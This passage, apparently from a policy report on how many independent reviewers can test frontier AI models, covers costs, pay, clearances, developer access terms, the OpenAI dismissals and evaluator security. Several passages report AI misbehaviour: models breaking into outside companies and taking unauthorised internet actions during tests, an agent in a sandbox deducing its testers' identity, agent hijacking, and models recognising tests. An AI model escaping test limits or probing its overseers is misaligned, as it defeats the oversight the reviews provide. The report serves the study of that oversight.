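A smaller part of the pilot was closer to a review. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the data. They could not identify any, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per category substantially. The team had a specific claim to check and a short deadline, conditions a university lab can work with.

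Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. The partnerships began in February, and only Stanford had finished its write-up when the company published its account in August. At a rate of three groups every six months, Anthropic would support six a year, however many academics applied. It also chose groups it already knew, so a lab without such contacts might have to wait longer.

### Research grants do not pay for reviews

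An Alignment Project grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, will support five researchers full time for two years, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026). They will study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. If each researcher works 1,600 hours a year, the team will work 16,000 hours in total, enough time for 33 standard reviews.

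None of those hours is set aside for reviews. The research could still make reviews more reliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The research also trains people in a skill reviewers need. The fund spreads this training across countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its fellows are among four Canadian researchers with grants.

### What keeps academics from doing more

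#### Computing costs

The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of model credits in four weeks, or roughly £300,000 at an assumed $1.33 to the pound. An academic group paying for those credits itself would spend about two-thirds of an average grant on one investigation. The fund also offers its own computing resources, but a research grant may not cover an unplanned review.

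Free credits from developers help, but developers can withdraw them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding and model access they needed had partial independence at most. The problem is worst where funding is scarcest, and they cite a UN figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources.

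#### Timing

Academic groups without early access can review a model only after its release. Even with early access, a test window of a few days may fall in the middle of a teaching term. A peer-reviewed paper usually takes months, and by then the developer may have released a better model. The Spanish team avoided that delay by posting its report in the same month it ran its tests, but hiring and promotion committees may give less credit for a test report than for a paper at a leading conference.

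#### Student turnover

Students do much of the practical work in most research groups, and they leave when they graduate. If a doctorate takes four years and a student spends the first year learning to test frontier models, the group gets three useful years from her before it has to train a replacement, and she may well take a job at an AI company. A permanent evaluation organization can maintain its test software and retain what it learned about a developer, but a university group would need long-term technical staff to do the same.

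#### Industry money

*The Alignment Project*, a UK government page for grant applicants, lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the project's funders. Combining their money with funds from governments and charities gives any one company less influence over a grant, but a research group that relies on industry funding still has a reason not to offend the industry.

Reviewers can also be less critical when they share friends and assumptions with company staff. Kalkar and colleagues warn that many evaluators belong to the same social networks as company staff and hold similar views about AI risk. Academics from other fields might reduce this problem, though they would need more training.

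### Legal risk and safe harbours

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards by asking it for help with a weapon breaks the developer's terms of service, just as a criminal making the same request would. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that some researchers avoid such tests, or keep the results to themselves, because they fear losing their accounts or facing legal action.

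The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish research done in good faith. The legal part is a commitment not to sue, and the technical part protects researchers' accounts. In return, researchers would have to protect privacy, avoid harming users and not disrupt the service. The promise would hold even if the findings exposed the company to criticism.

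Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* says more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 in support of safeguarding this research. The letter noted that people who look for security flaws in ordinary software already have promises from companies, established disclosure rules and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

Researchers can apply to companies' access programmes, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* calls these an inadequate substitute because they represent too few communities, have too little funding and are not independent of the companies. The o3-mini test supports part of this criticism, since OpenAI's filter blocked almost half of the requests even though OpenAI had selected the team.

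There has been some progress in protecting researchers. HackerOne, a security company, has published a framework for companies to authorise good-faith AI research and protect the people who do it, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. Researchers petitioned the US Copyright Office for protection under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks. The Justice Department and members of Congress also called for specific protections, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

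Brundage and colleagues support safe harbours with conditions. Researchers would have to follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and not take or misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had done so. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid cases where neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm that an audit should have caught.

A safe harbour would probably help most with testing after release, when any academic can open an account. It would not give anyone early access or computing power, so it would add few pre-deployment evaluations.

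### Academics as part-time auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose to train and accredit academics, including graduate students, as auditors. Academics would get extra income and relevant experience, and the field would gain reviewers who don't depend on AI companies for a living. A basic certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could help with limited tasks such as technical analysis.

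Kalkar and colleagues say that neither the criteria nor the institutions to certify AI evaluators exist yet. They suggest testing evaluators' skill as forensic laboratories do, sometimes with test cases hidden among real ones, and requiring evaluators to renew their certificates. An accreditation programme would also need a rule for students who audit a company and then apply for a job there.

Suppose 200 academics each gave 10% of a 1,600-hour working year to reviewing. That is 20 more people than the low estimate of the pool, but less than a quarter of the high estimate. The hours for training and coordination are also assumptions.

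| Step | Calculation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 200 × 160 | 32,000 |
| Training | 200 × 40 | −8,000 |
| Coordination | 200 × 24 | −4,800 |
| Left for reviews | 200 × 96 | 19,200 |

The 32,000 hours would be enough for about 67 standard reviews at 480 hours each, or 40 after allowing for training and coordination. If an experienced reviewer had to spend 80 hours leading each one, the 40 reviews would also take 3,200 hours from the existing pool, or the full working time of two people.

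The mix of skills could sharply reduce the number of reviews. If only 20 of the 200 were biologists, they would have 1,920 hours a year between them, enough for four standard biology reviews.

Academics also have to be available when the review takes place. Each has 96 hours, or 12 working days, so five of them could complete a standard review within the EU Code's 20 business days if they all stopped their other work. If each could spare only half a day a week, they would contribute 16 hours each in that period, and the review would need 30 people. Academics who review part-time would therefore suit company-level reviews better, because a developer and its reviewers could schedule those for the summer.

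## How fast the pool of reviewers can grow

The pool of reviewers grows only if newcomers become competent faster than existing reviewers leave. One year's change is:

**next year's reviewers = this year's reviewers × (1 − loss rate) + newcomers trained**

People learn to review mostly by working with experienced reviewers, so the number of new reviewers each year cannot exceed the number of senior reviewers times the number of people each can fully train in that year.

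Suppose the pool has 300 people, 90 of them senior, and 15% of the pool, or 45 people, leave each year. If each senior reviewer trains one newcomer a year, the pool grows 15% to 345. If each trains two, it grows 45% to 435. If only half of them train one newcomer each, the 45 newcomers replace the 45 who leave and the pool does not grow.

What happens after the first year depends on how quickly junior reviewers become senior enough to train others. The table continues the same example.

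| Trainees per senior reviewer | Promotions | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Enough to keep 30% of the pool senior | 345 | 397 | 456 |
| One | None | 345 | 370 | 379 |
| Two | Enough to keep 30% of the pool senior | 435 | 631 | 915 |
| Two | None | 435 | 523 | 574 |

If each trainer takes one trainee and no trainees are promoted, growth falls from 15% in the first year to under 3% in the third. A field that hires many beginners but loses them before they can teach will therefore grow much more slowly than you would expect from its first-year hiring.

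### Training newcomers

The people who train newcomers usually have other work. For example, in a job advert, METR expects a research lead to set a team's research agenda, hire and develop researchers, check their work and catch mistakes early.

Training also takes time away from reviews. Assuming each trainee needs 320 hours of a senior reviewer's time a year (a fifth of 1,600 working hours), 90 trainees need 28,800 hours, as much as 60 standard reviews. An organisation with a full calendar may put off training, which leaves it with fewer reviewers the following year.

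How long a newcomer takes to become competent is uncertain, and the three years of relevant work in the EU Code's list of qualifications are only indicative. In the model, if a newcomer needs two years of supervision instead of one, each senior reviewer trains half as many people per year, and the 15% growth in the example disappears.

Fellowships and courses can do part of this training. MATS pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and ARENA teaches the engineering skills. Their graduates still need practice on real reviews, and some will go to developers or into research that has little to do with testing models. Suppose 200 people a year finished such programmes and a quarter of them joined reviewer organisations. Those 50 recruits would fill just over half of the 90 training places in the example.

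The programmes could help more by shortening the supervision each recruit needs. If a course halved it, a senior reviewer could train two people in the time one takes now, and growth in the example would rise from 15% to 45%. A course with one teacher and thirty students also takes less of experienced people's time than mentoring each student individually, which matters particularly if the mentors would otherwise be reviewing models.

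Some of the work is hard to teach in a course because the tests keep going out of date. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", and Cisco built its own internal test for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Newcomers who have only learned to run existing tests will soon need someone to teach them to design new ones.

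People who want mandatory audits worry about how long it takes to train reviewers. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, finds that too few people have the skills the stricter proposals require and that training more may take longer than many realise. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of those skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about corporate governance. Nat Purser of AVERI called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable.

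### Pay

The table compares salaries at reviewers' employers with those at AI companies. The UK figures come from *Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute job advert that closed in September 2026. The America First Policy Institute gives the federal salary limits for 2025 and the company median, and Business Standard gives METR's top advertised salary. The professors' pay comes from Celia Ford's article in the same newsletter issue as Hashim's article on GPT-5.6.

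| Employer | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, most offers | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| US government, most staff | up to $195,200 |
| US government, limit including bonuses | $250,600 |
| METR | up to $503,000 |
| AI companies, median software engineer | over $500,000 |
| US universities, median professor of philosophy, politics or economics | $80,000 to $124,000 |

The UK institute pays well by civil service standards. It places the red-team job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital staff and adds a technical allowance to the base salary. At the top level the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of base salary and allowance combined. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, or about £21,600 a year at that level.

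The British institute's highest salary converts to about $195,000, almost exactly the limit for most US federal staff, so the US pay limit alone cannot explain why the US centre has so many fewer technical staff. The centre's much smaller budget and repeated changes of leadership are likelier reasons. Competition for staff probably matters too, since the centre recruits in the same country as most of the leading developers.

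METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, but it cannot offer shares. Its president, Chris Painter, raised this in a Business Insider interview, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Shares can be worth far more than salary. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. At that value, a $100,000 stake from the start of 2023 would have grown to as much as $22.5 million, before allowing for dilution from new investors.

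People who enter public service sometimes also give up shares they already own. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the UK institute, sold his Anthropic stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the choice "expensive". In the US, federal ethics rules can require new staff to sell most of their shares in private technology companies. The America First Policy Institute thinks this puts experts off.

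Some people accept the lower pay anyway. Many of the UK institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star. The institute can offer them early access to several companies' models, direct contact with ministers and freedom from pressure to ship a product. These benefits cost little, but they probably appeal most to people who already care about AI risk, and there may be too few of them to increase the institute's staff several times over.

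### Government recruitment

An applicant to the UK red team goes through up to six stages: an initial assessment, a screening call, a research interview, a technical test, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. If we assume that each stage takes two weeks and the successful candidate then gives three months' notice, the post would stay empty for about six months, not counting security checks. The institute is flexible on nationality and encourages applications from people who do not meet the standard civil service requirements.

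In the ordinary US hiring process, agencies must rank candidates by fixed rules and meet quotas for interviews. Until 2028, they can skip most of this for technical AI jobs under "direct-hire authority", which covers posts with a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. The America First Policy Institute concludes that attracting suitable candidates is now harder than selecting them. Faster paperwork would therefore help less than better pay or a more secure budget.

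In some cases, agencies can give an employee a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the government's personnel office, as long as total pay stays under $250,600. The personnel office could also classify certain AI jobs as critical positions, for which pay can exceed that limit.

Temporary appointments are another option. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month, so many people are willing to work for the government, but few of them are likely to know how to evaluate a frontier model. A recruit who needs a year to learn will have at most one year left to do reviews.

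The America First Policy Institute also proposes a reserve of private-sector experts who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their jobs. That is up to 1,040 hours each, enough for two standard reviews. The reserve would suit specialists who are hard to hire full time, such as biologists at drug companies. An engineer who stayed on a frontier developer's payroll would not add to the pool, because she would not be an outsider.

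### Losses to developers

A loss rate of 15% means the average reviewer stays six to seven years, though some will leave much sooner. Staff at the UK institute have described their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave. If the average stay were three years, a third of the pool would leave each year, and the pool in the example would shrink from 300 to 290 even with 90 newcomers.

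Staff retention at the AI companies gives a rough comparison. Stepmark's *August 7th Newsletter*, citing The Next Web, reports retention of about 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI, but doesn't specify the period. If the figures cover one year, the companies lose 20% to 33% of their staff annually. If they cover two, the annual rate is 11% to 18%, with 15% near the middle. Reviewers may stay longer than company staff because they believe in the work, or leave sooner because a company offers to double their pay.

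The pool's growth depends on who leaves as well as how many. AI companies have the most to gain from hiring experienced people, who also train newcomers. If all 45 people who left in the example's first year were senior and nobody replaced them, only 45 people would remain to train newcomers. The pool would still reach 345 in the first year but would fall to 338 in the second.

Developers compete hard for a small number of specialists. Fortune (2025) reported an industry estimate that there were fewer than 1,000 top AI research scientists worldwide. The estimate is old, and it covers a different group from reviewers, many of whom are engineers or biologists. But developers are likely to also want to recruit people who can get the most out of a frontier model.

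Companies are also hiring critics from universities. Ford names three economists (Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas) and two philosophers (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin) who left academic posts for the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median professor's salary. Ford thinks access may tempt people even more than money, since outsiders can't see a company's most important decisions. None of the five was mainly a tester of frontier models, so their moves are stronger evidence of the companies' appeal to academics than of a loss of reviewers.

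Ford considers every expert hired by industry a loss to non-profit and public research. One reply is that people who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A former reviewer can improve a developer's internal tests, and a former company researcher knows where to look for problems. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding it, and the UK institute employs alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

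This reply is strongest when people move in both directions. Suppose 20 experienced company employees join the pool in the year that 45 reviewers leave. They need little training, so they can join in addition to the 90 newcomers, and the pool grows by 22% instead of 15%. When people move only towards the companies, the public may still get safer models, but it has fewer outsiders who can check whether the models are safe.

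The benefit also depends on whether former colleagues can still talk to one another. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed that description and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

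### Is money or people the tighter limit?

Barnes told Business Insider that METR would like to be many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find enough qualified staff. 金融界 relayed the interview on 3 August 2026, when METR had about 35 employees. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said in the same article that he would be very happy if the whole field had ten times as many people.

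The $71 million in commitments that METR announced on 14 August would pay 35 people the top advertised salary of $503,000 for four years. METR also has other costs, but it can afford to hire more people than it has. If it found and hired another 100 people at that salary, wages for all 135 would be about $68 million a year, and METR would soon be short of money again.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University told CNBC that "to a degree, the problem, as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model. Money is a bigger problem for most of the field than for METR. Redwood spent far more than it took in during 2024, and academic groups often cannot pay for the computing a review needs.

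Governments face different limits on hiring reviewers. Doubling the US centre's staff from about 25 could use up almost its whole budget before any spending on computing, because 50 salaries at the usual federal limit would total $9.8 million a year. The UK institute could afford many more salaries, so it is probably short of suitable people, as METR is.

More money enlarges the pool if it pays for training, keeps people who would otherwise leave, or attracts people from AI companies and neighbouring fields, but not if one evaluator uses it to hire another's staff.

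Painter thinks more company employees would want to join METR if there were a clear regulatory system, and that the field could then grow very quickly. There may be many people to recruit, since more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI may be developing faster than people can control. If one in twenty of them became a reviewer, the pool would gain about 65 people, most of whom would already know how frontier models work. But people who signed the letter may not be willing to give up their shares to become reviewers, and cooling-off periods would keep some of them from reviewing their former employers.

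### Growth so far

The largest reviewer organisations have grown faster than 15% a year. The UK institute's technical staff grew by nearly 80% a year on average up to June 2026, if the figure of about 30 reported for its first year dates from the middle of that year. METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and about 35 by early August. That is a 17% increase in under four months, but the increase is only five people and both figures are rounded.

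This growth overstates how fast the pool is growing. The UK institute recruited from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and some of those people could already do the work. METR hired researchers from top PhD programmes between March and June, but it also made some of its contractors permanent and took on operations and policy staff. Those contractors may now give METR more of their time, but they were already in the pool.

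METR's output has not yet risen with its staff. It has published ten reviews since March 2026, five by the end of June and five after that. The reviews differ a lot in size, so this count is a rough measure of output. METR was already investing heavily in hiring early in the year, so some recent recruits may still be learning.

The lead on Epoch AI's index changes hands about as often as it used to. Ten models took it in the 17 months from February 2024 and seven in the next twelve, or about seven a year in both periods. The total number of releases that need a review may still have risen.

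Developers are also hiring, which increases competition for people who can test models. *AI #161 Part 1* (thezvi, March 2026) noted that OpenAI planned to double its workforce. Even if that took two years, the workforce would grow about 41% a year. The reviewer pool in the example grows at a similar rate, 45%, only when every senior reviewer trains two people.

New laws could raise demand more suddenly. According to Irwin, a Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. If it covered the five US developers, together they would need 15 risk evaluations and five audits a year. The legislature is still negotiating the final text.

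A law can allow for slow growth in the number of reviewers. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they are working on a federal bill that would use independent auditors. Jacobs said it would include a transition period in which the government does some of the work while the auditors build capacity. That would give the auditors time to train people, but the US centre would have to grow first to do the government's share.

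## How clearances, confidentiality and access limit who can review

A trained reviewer usually cannot start testing an unreleased model as soon as she is hired. For some reviews, a government has to clear her to see secret information. The developer has to give her access to the model, and she then needs enough time and computing power to reach a finding. If half of the reviewers who reached each of these three steps got past it, one in eight could complete a review that required all three.

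A molecular biologist who has just joined an independent evaluator may want to find out whether new models help people make weapons. The work she can do depends on which secrets the review involves and who controls them.

### Government secrets

Much review work needs no clearance. The US centre at NIST leads the government's unclassified evaluations, though its 2026 agreements with developers also support testing in classified environments. Reviewers can find serious problems without secret information. In July 2025 the centre's staff tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two new security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. When they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, the attack worked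 about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on other websites.

Clearance matters when a reviewer must compare a model's answers with government secrets. A biologist without clearance may be able to tell that a model's advice is correct, but not whether it solves a problem that held back a past weapons programme. In cyber, a reviewer may need to know whether an intelligence agency is already aware of a flaw the model found. The UK institute, AISI, said in 2024 that one reason for government testing is that state evaluators can draw on national security expertise that others lack. Tests for loss of control depend much less on government secrets.

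The main UK clearances are Security Check, for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting, for top-secret material. The US has Secret and Top Secret clearances, and its Department of Energy has a separate Q clearance for nuclear weapons information. In both countries an applicant needs a sponsor, so the biologist cannot apply on her own. If her employer has no government work that requires clearance, she may have no way to get cleared.

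Nationality requirements narrow the group further. The US normally clears only its own citizens, which rules out many foreign researchers at American evaluators and universities. British rules vary more by post, but applicants need enough of a record in the UK for officials to check. The UK institute's flexibility on nationality therefore probably helps it more with unclassified work than with classified work.

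A team can reduce the problem by having uncleared staff build and run the tests, while a cleared specialist judges only the answers that require secret knowledge. If judging those answers takes 10% of a standard 480-hour review, or 48 hours, a cleared biologist with 800 hours a year for reviews could support 16 reviews, compared with fewer than two if she did all the work herself. But she could not fully explain her judgement to her uncleared colleagues or the public, who would have to take it on trust.

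Secrecy can also extend to the rules for a review. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the US centre had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Three months later, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government was not publishing its framework for reviewing models, which annoyed smaller AI companies. An outside evaluator who cannot read the framework would struggle to take over any of the government's testing.

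### Company secrets

To test a single model, the biologist will probably have to sign a confidentiality agreement. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard one, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. In return, METR got access that ordinary customers do not have, including to a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought (the unedited text of its reasoning).

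Longer reviews inside a company require more negotiation. Information that a company considers a trade secret may also be exactly what a reviewer needs to judge a risk. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and is now developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
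2. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public.
3. Those in the third tier have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on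 alignment risks.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, chose its own reviewer, METR.

The biologist would have less freedom if she worked at SecureBio, one of the few evaluators that specialise in biology. SecureBio is in the first tier, which has the weakest publication rights of the three. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights afterwards.

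#### OpenAI's terms

Each of OpenAI's four November 2026 agreements covers a specific set of questions. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements. A dash means only that the table gives no specific term.

| Evaluator and developer | Scope | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
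| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | — | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports, with confidential evidence redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; a second assessment is under discussion | — | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
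| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Researchers who can explain the tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | — | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish some |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six staff can examine code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons, to protect its intellectual property or because of technical difficulties, but it has agreed not to withhold data simply because they make the company look bad.

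Apollo's team also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. thezvi quotes Apollo's statement that if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact. It may also take up a lot of reviewers' time, since verifying a brief remark from records could take days.

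METR has more freedom within its narrower subject. It will study one training run, for which it can set its own priorities and decide how to search for bad behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed.

Confidentiality also divides an evaluator's staff into separate teams. If the six people at Anthropic are all among METR's 25 named technical staff, they are nearly a quarter of the total. A separate team of six at OpenAI would bring the share to nearly half. METR uses information barriers to protect sensitive material, so it may not be able to move people freely between the teams when one has spare time.

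### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She says only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, who can tell reviewers what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

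OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. CNBC reports that Anthropic made the same point about standards in September. OpenAI also says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a post in which the company calls the access "deep" and describes the agreements as a first phase. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading AI companies.

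The critics are right about the promise, since employees can normally talk to their colleagues without asking the company first and Apollo's team cannot. How much this weakens the findings depends on the question. Apollo mainly needs training data and checkpoints to judge whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and OpenAI has agreed to provide a selection of both. Knowing what employees noticed and said to one another would help much more in judging whether models have ever tried to work against their developers during internal use.

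Anthropic's terms for METR come closer to what Altman promised, but they apply only to METR. METR has asked for more consistent terms across the industry. The day before Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Formal access is less useful if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

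Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR in that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason.

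Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang wrote that remaining employees would conclude they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

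OpenAI's account is very different. In a 9 October statement, quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says a thorough investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what their letter covered. OpenAI also says it did not fire them for raising safety concerns, has never fired anyone for that reason, and is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

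There is too little public evidence to decide between the two accounts, because OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled or how. Korbak and Balesni both worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI signed about six weeks later.

The dismissals may slow reviews even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who are unsure what they may share will probably ask a manager or lawyer first. A question that an engineer could answer in five minutes might then take two days, a third of a test window of six working days.

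### Short test windows and shared interfaces

Once the developer has admitted the biologist, she needs enough time with the model. Axios reported that by July 2026 some test windows had shrunk from weeks to days. In a survey published a year earlier by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company reported that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before release was more than two weeks, and another reported more than three. Those were the longest periods, so typical ones may already have been shorter.

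Researchers also often have to share a single rate-limited interface with other testers. Suppose a set of tests takes three days for a team with the whole interface to itself. If five teams share it equally, each needs 15 days, almost twice the eight-day window that SecureBio had for GPT-5.5. Adding reviewers would not help, because a sixth team would reduce every team's share.

These limits can also make a model look less capable than it is. AISI found that its results, including the difficulty of the tasks AI agents could solve, changed when it let the agents use more computing power during a test. In earlier work with the cybersecurity evaluator Irregular, it found that reviewers need to let recent models process large amounts of text to understand what those models can do in cyberattacks. A team with a low cap can test fewer tasks so that each runs at full length, but it may then miss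 a task on which the model is dangerous.

This may be the easiest limit on reviewers to remove. A developer could give each team a separate interface with a higher cap, though it would have to divert computing power from its own work. It could also start outside testing during training, as some evaluators want.

### Security at the evaluators

Developers have good reasons to ask how well a reviewer can protect what she sees. METR sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive:

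1. Published results.
2. Unpublished results that involve only public models, and the keys that give access to those models.
3. Results from private models, hidden reasoning, and keys to models that are unreleased or lack their normal safeguards.
4. Business secrets, such as model architecture, training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

METR had two security incidents in 2026. In March, one of its researchers, who had no access to the two most sensitive categories, ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the software with AI, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker got in, asked an agent for its access key, and spent about $600,000 in credits on public models over three weeks.

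METR didn't notice the theft at first, partly because its own tests use so much computing and it was used to seeing rate-limit errors, especially when testing unreleased models. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR got no bill that would have shown the theft.

The second incident began in early May, when attackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, repeatedly probed METR's public systems. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers did not find the flaw and that nobody stole sensitive data in either incident.

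Even a failed attack can interrupt reviews. While METR worked out how serious the May attack was, it turned off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data. It has since hired a security lead, increased its use of outside consultants and decided to hire a full-time security engineer.

#### Keeping models inside the test

Evaluators also have to stop the models they test from causing harm outside the test. They failed to do so when Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another failure, at the UK institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond their intended limits in tests at two outside partners.

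These incidents make reviewing harder, especially for cyber reviewers, who have to weaken a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. A more capable model is then more likely to escape a badly built test environment. Anthropic responded by halting outside cyber evaluations for a time, during which even fully qualified reviewers could not do them.

On 1 October 2026, the UK institute described changes to the security of its frontier evaluations and the work that remained. It had already found weaknesses in its defences. In an experiment published in April, it put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off software environment. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred the identity of one operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. In July, the institute described an exercise in which its engineers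 used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their research platform.

#### Why large evaluators have an advantage

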